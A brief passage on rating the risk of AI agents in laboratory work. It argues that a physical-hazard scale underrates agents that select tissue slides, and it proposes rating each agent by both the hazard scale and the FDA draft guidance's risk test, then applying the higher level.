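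A scale based on physical hazard would rate some work too low. An agent that selects tissue slides for a safety study cannot burst a vial, but it could cause a pathologist to miss a tumour. The risk test in the FDA's draft guidance suits that case better. A laboratory could rate each agent by both methods and apply the higher level.
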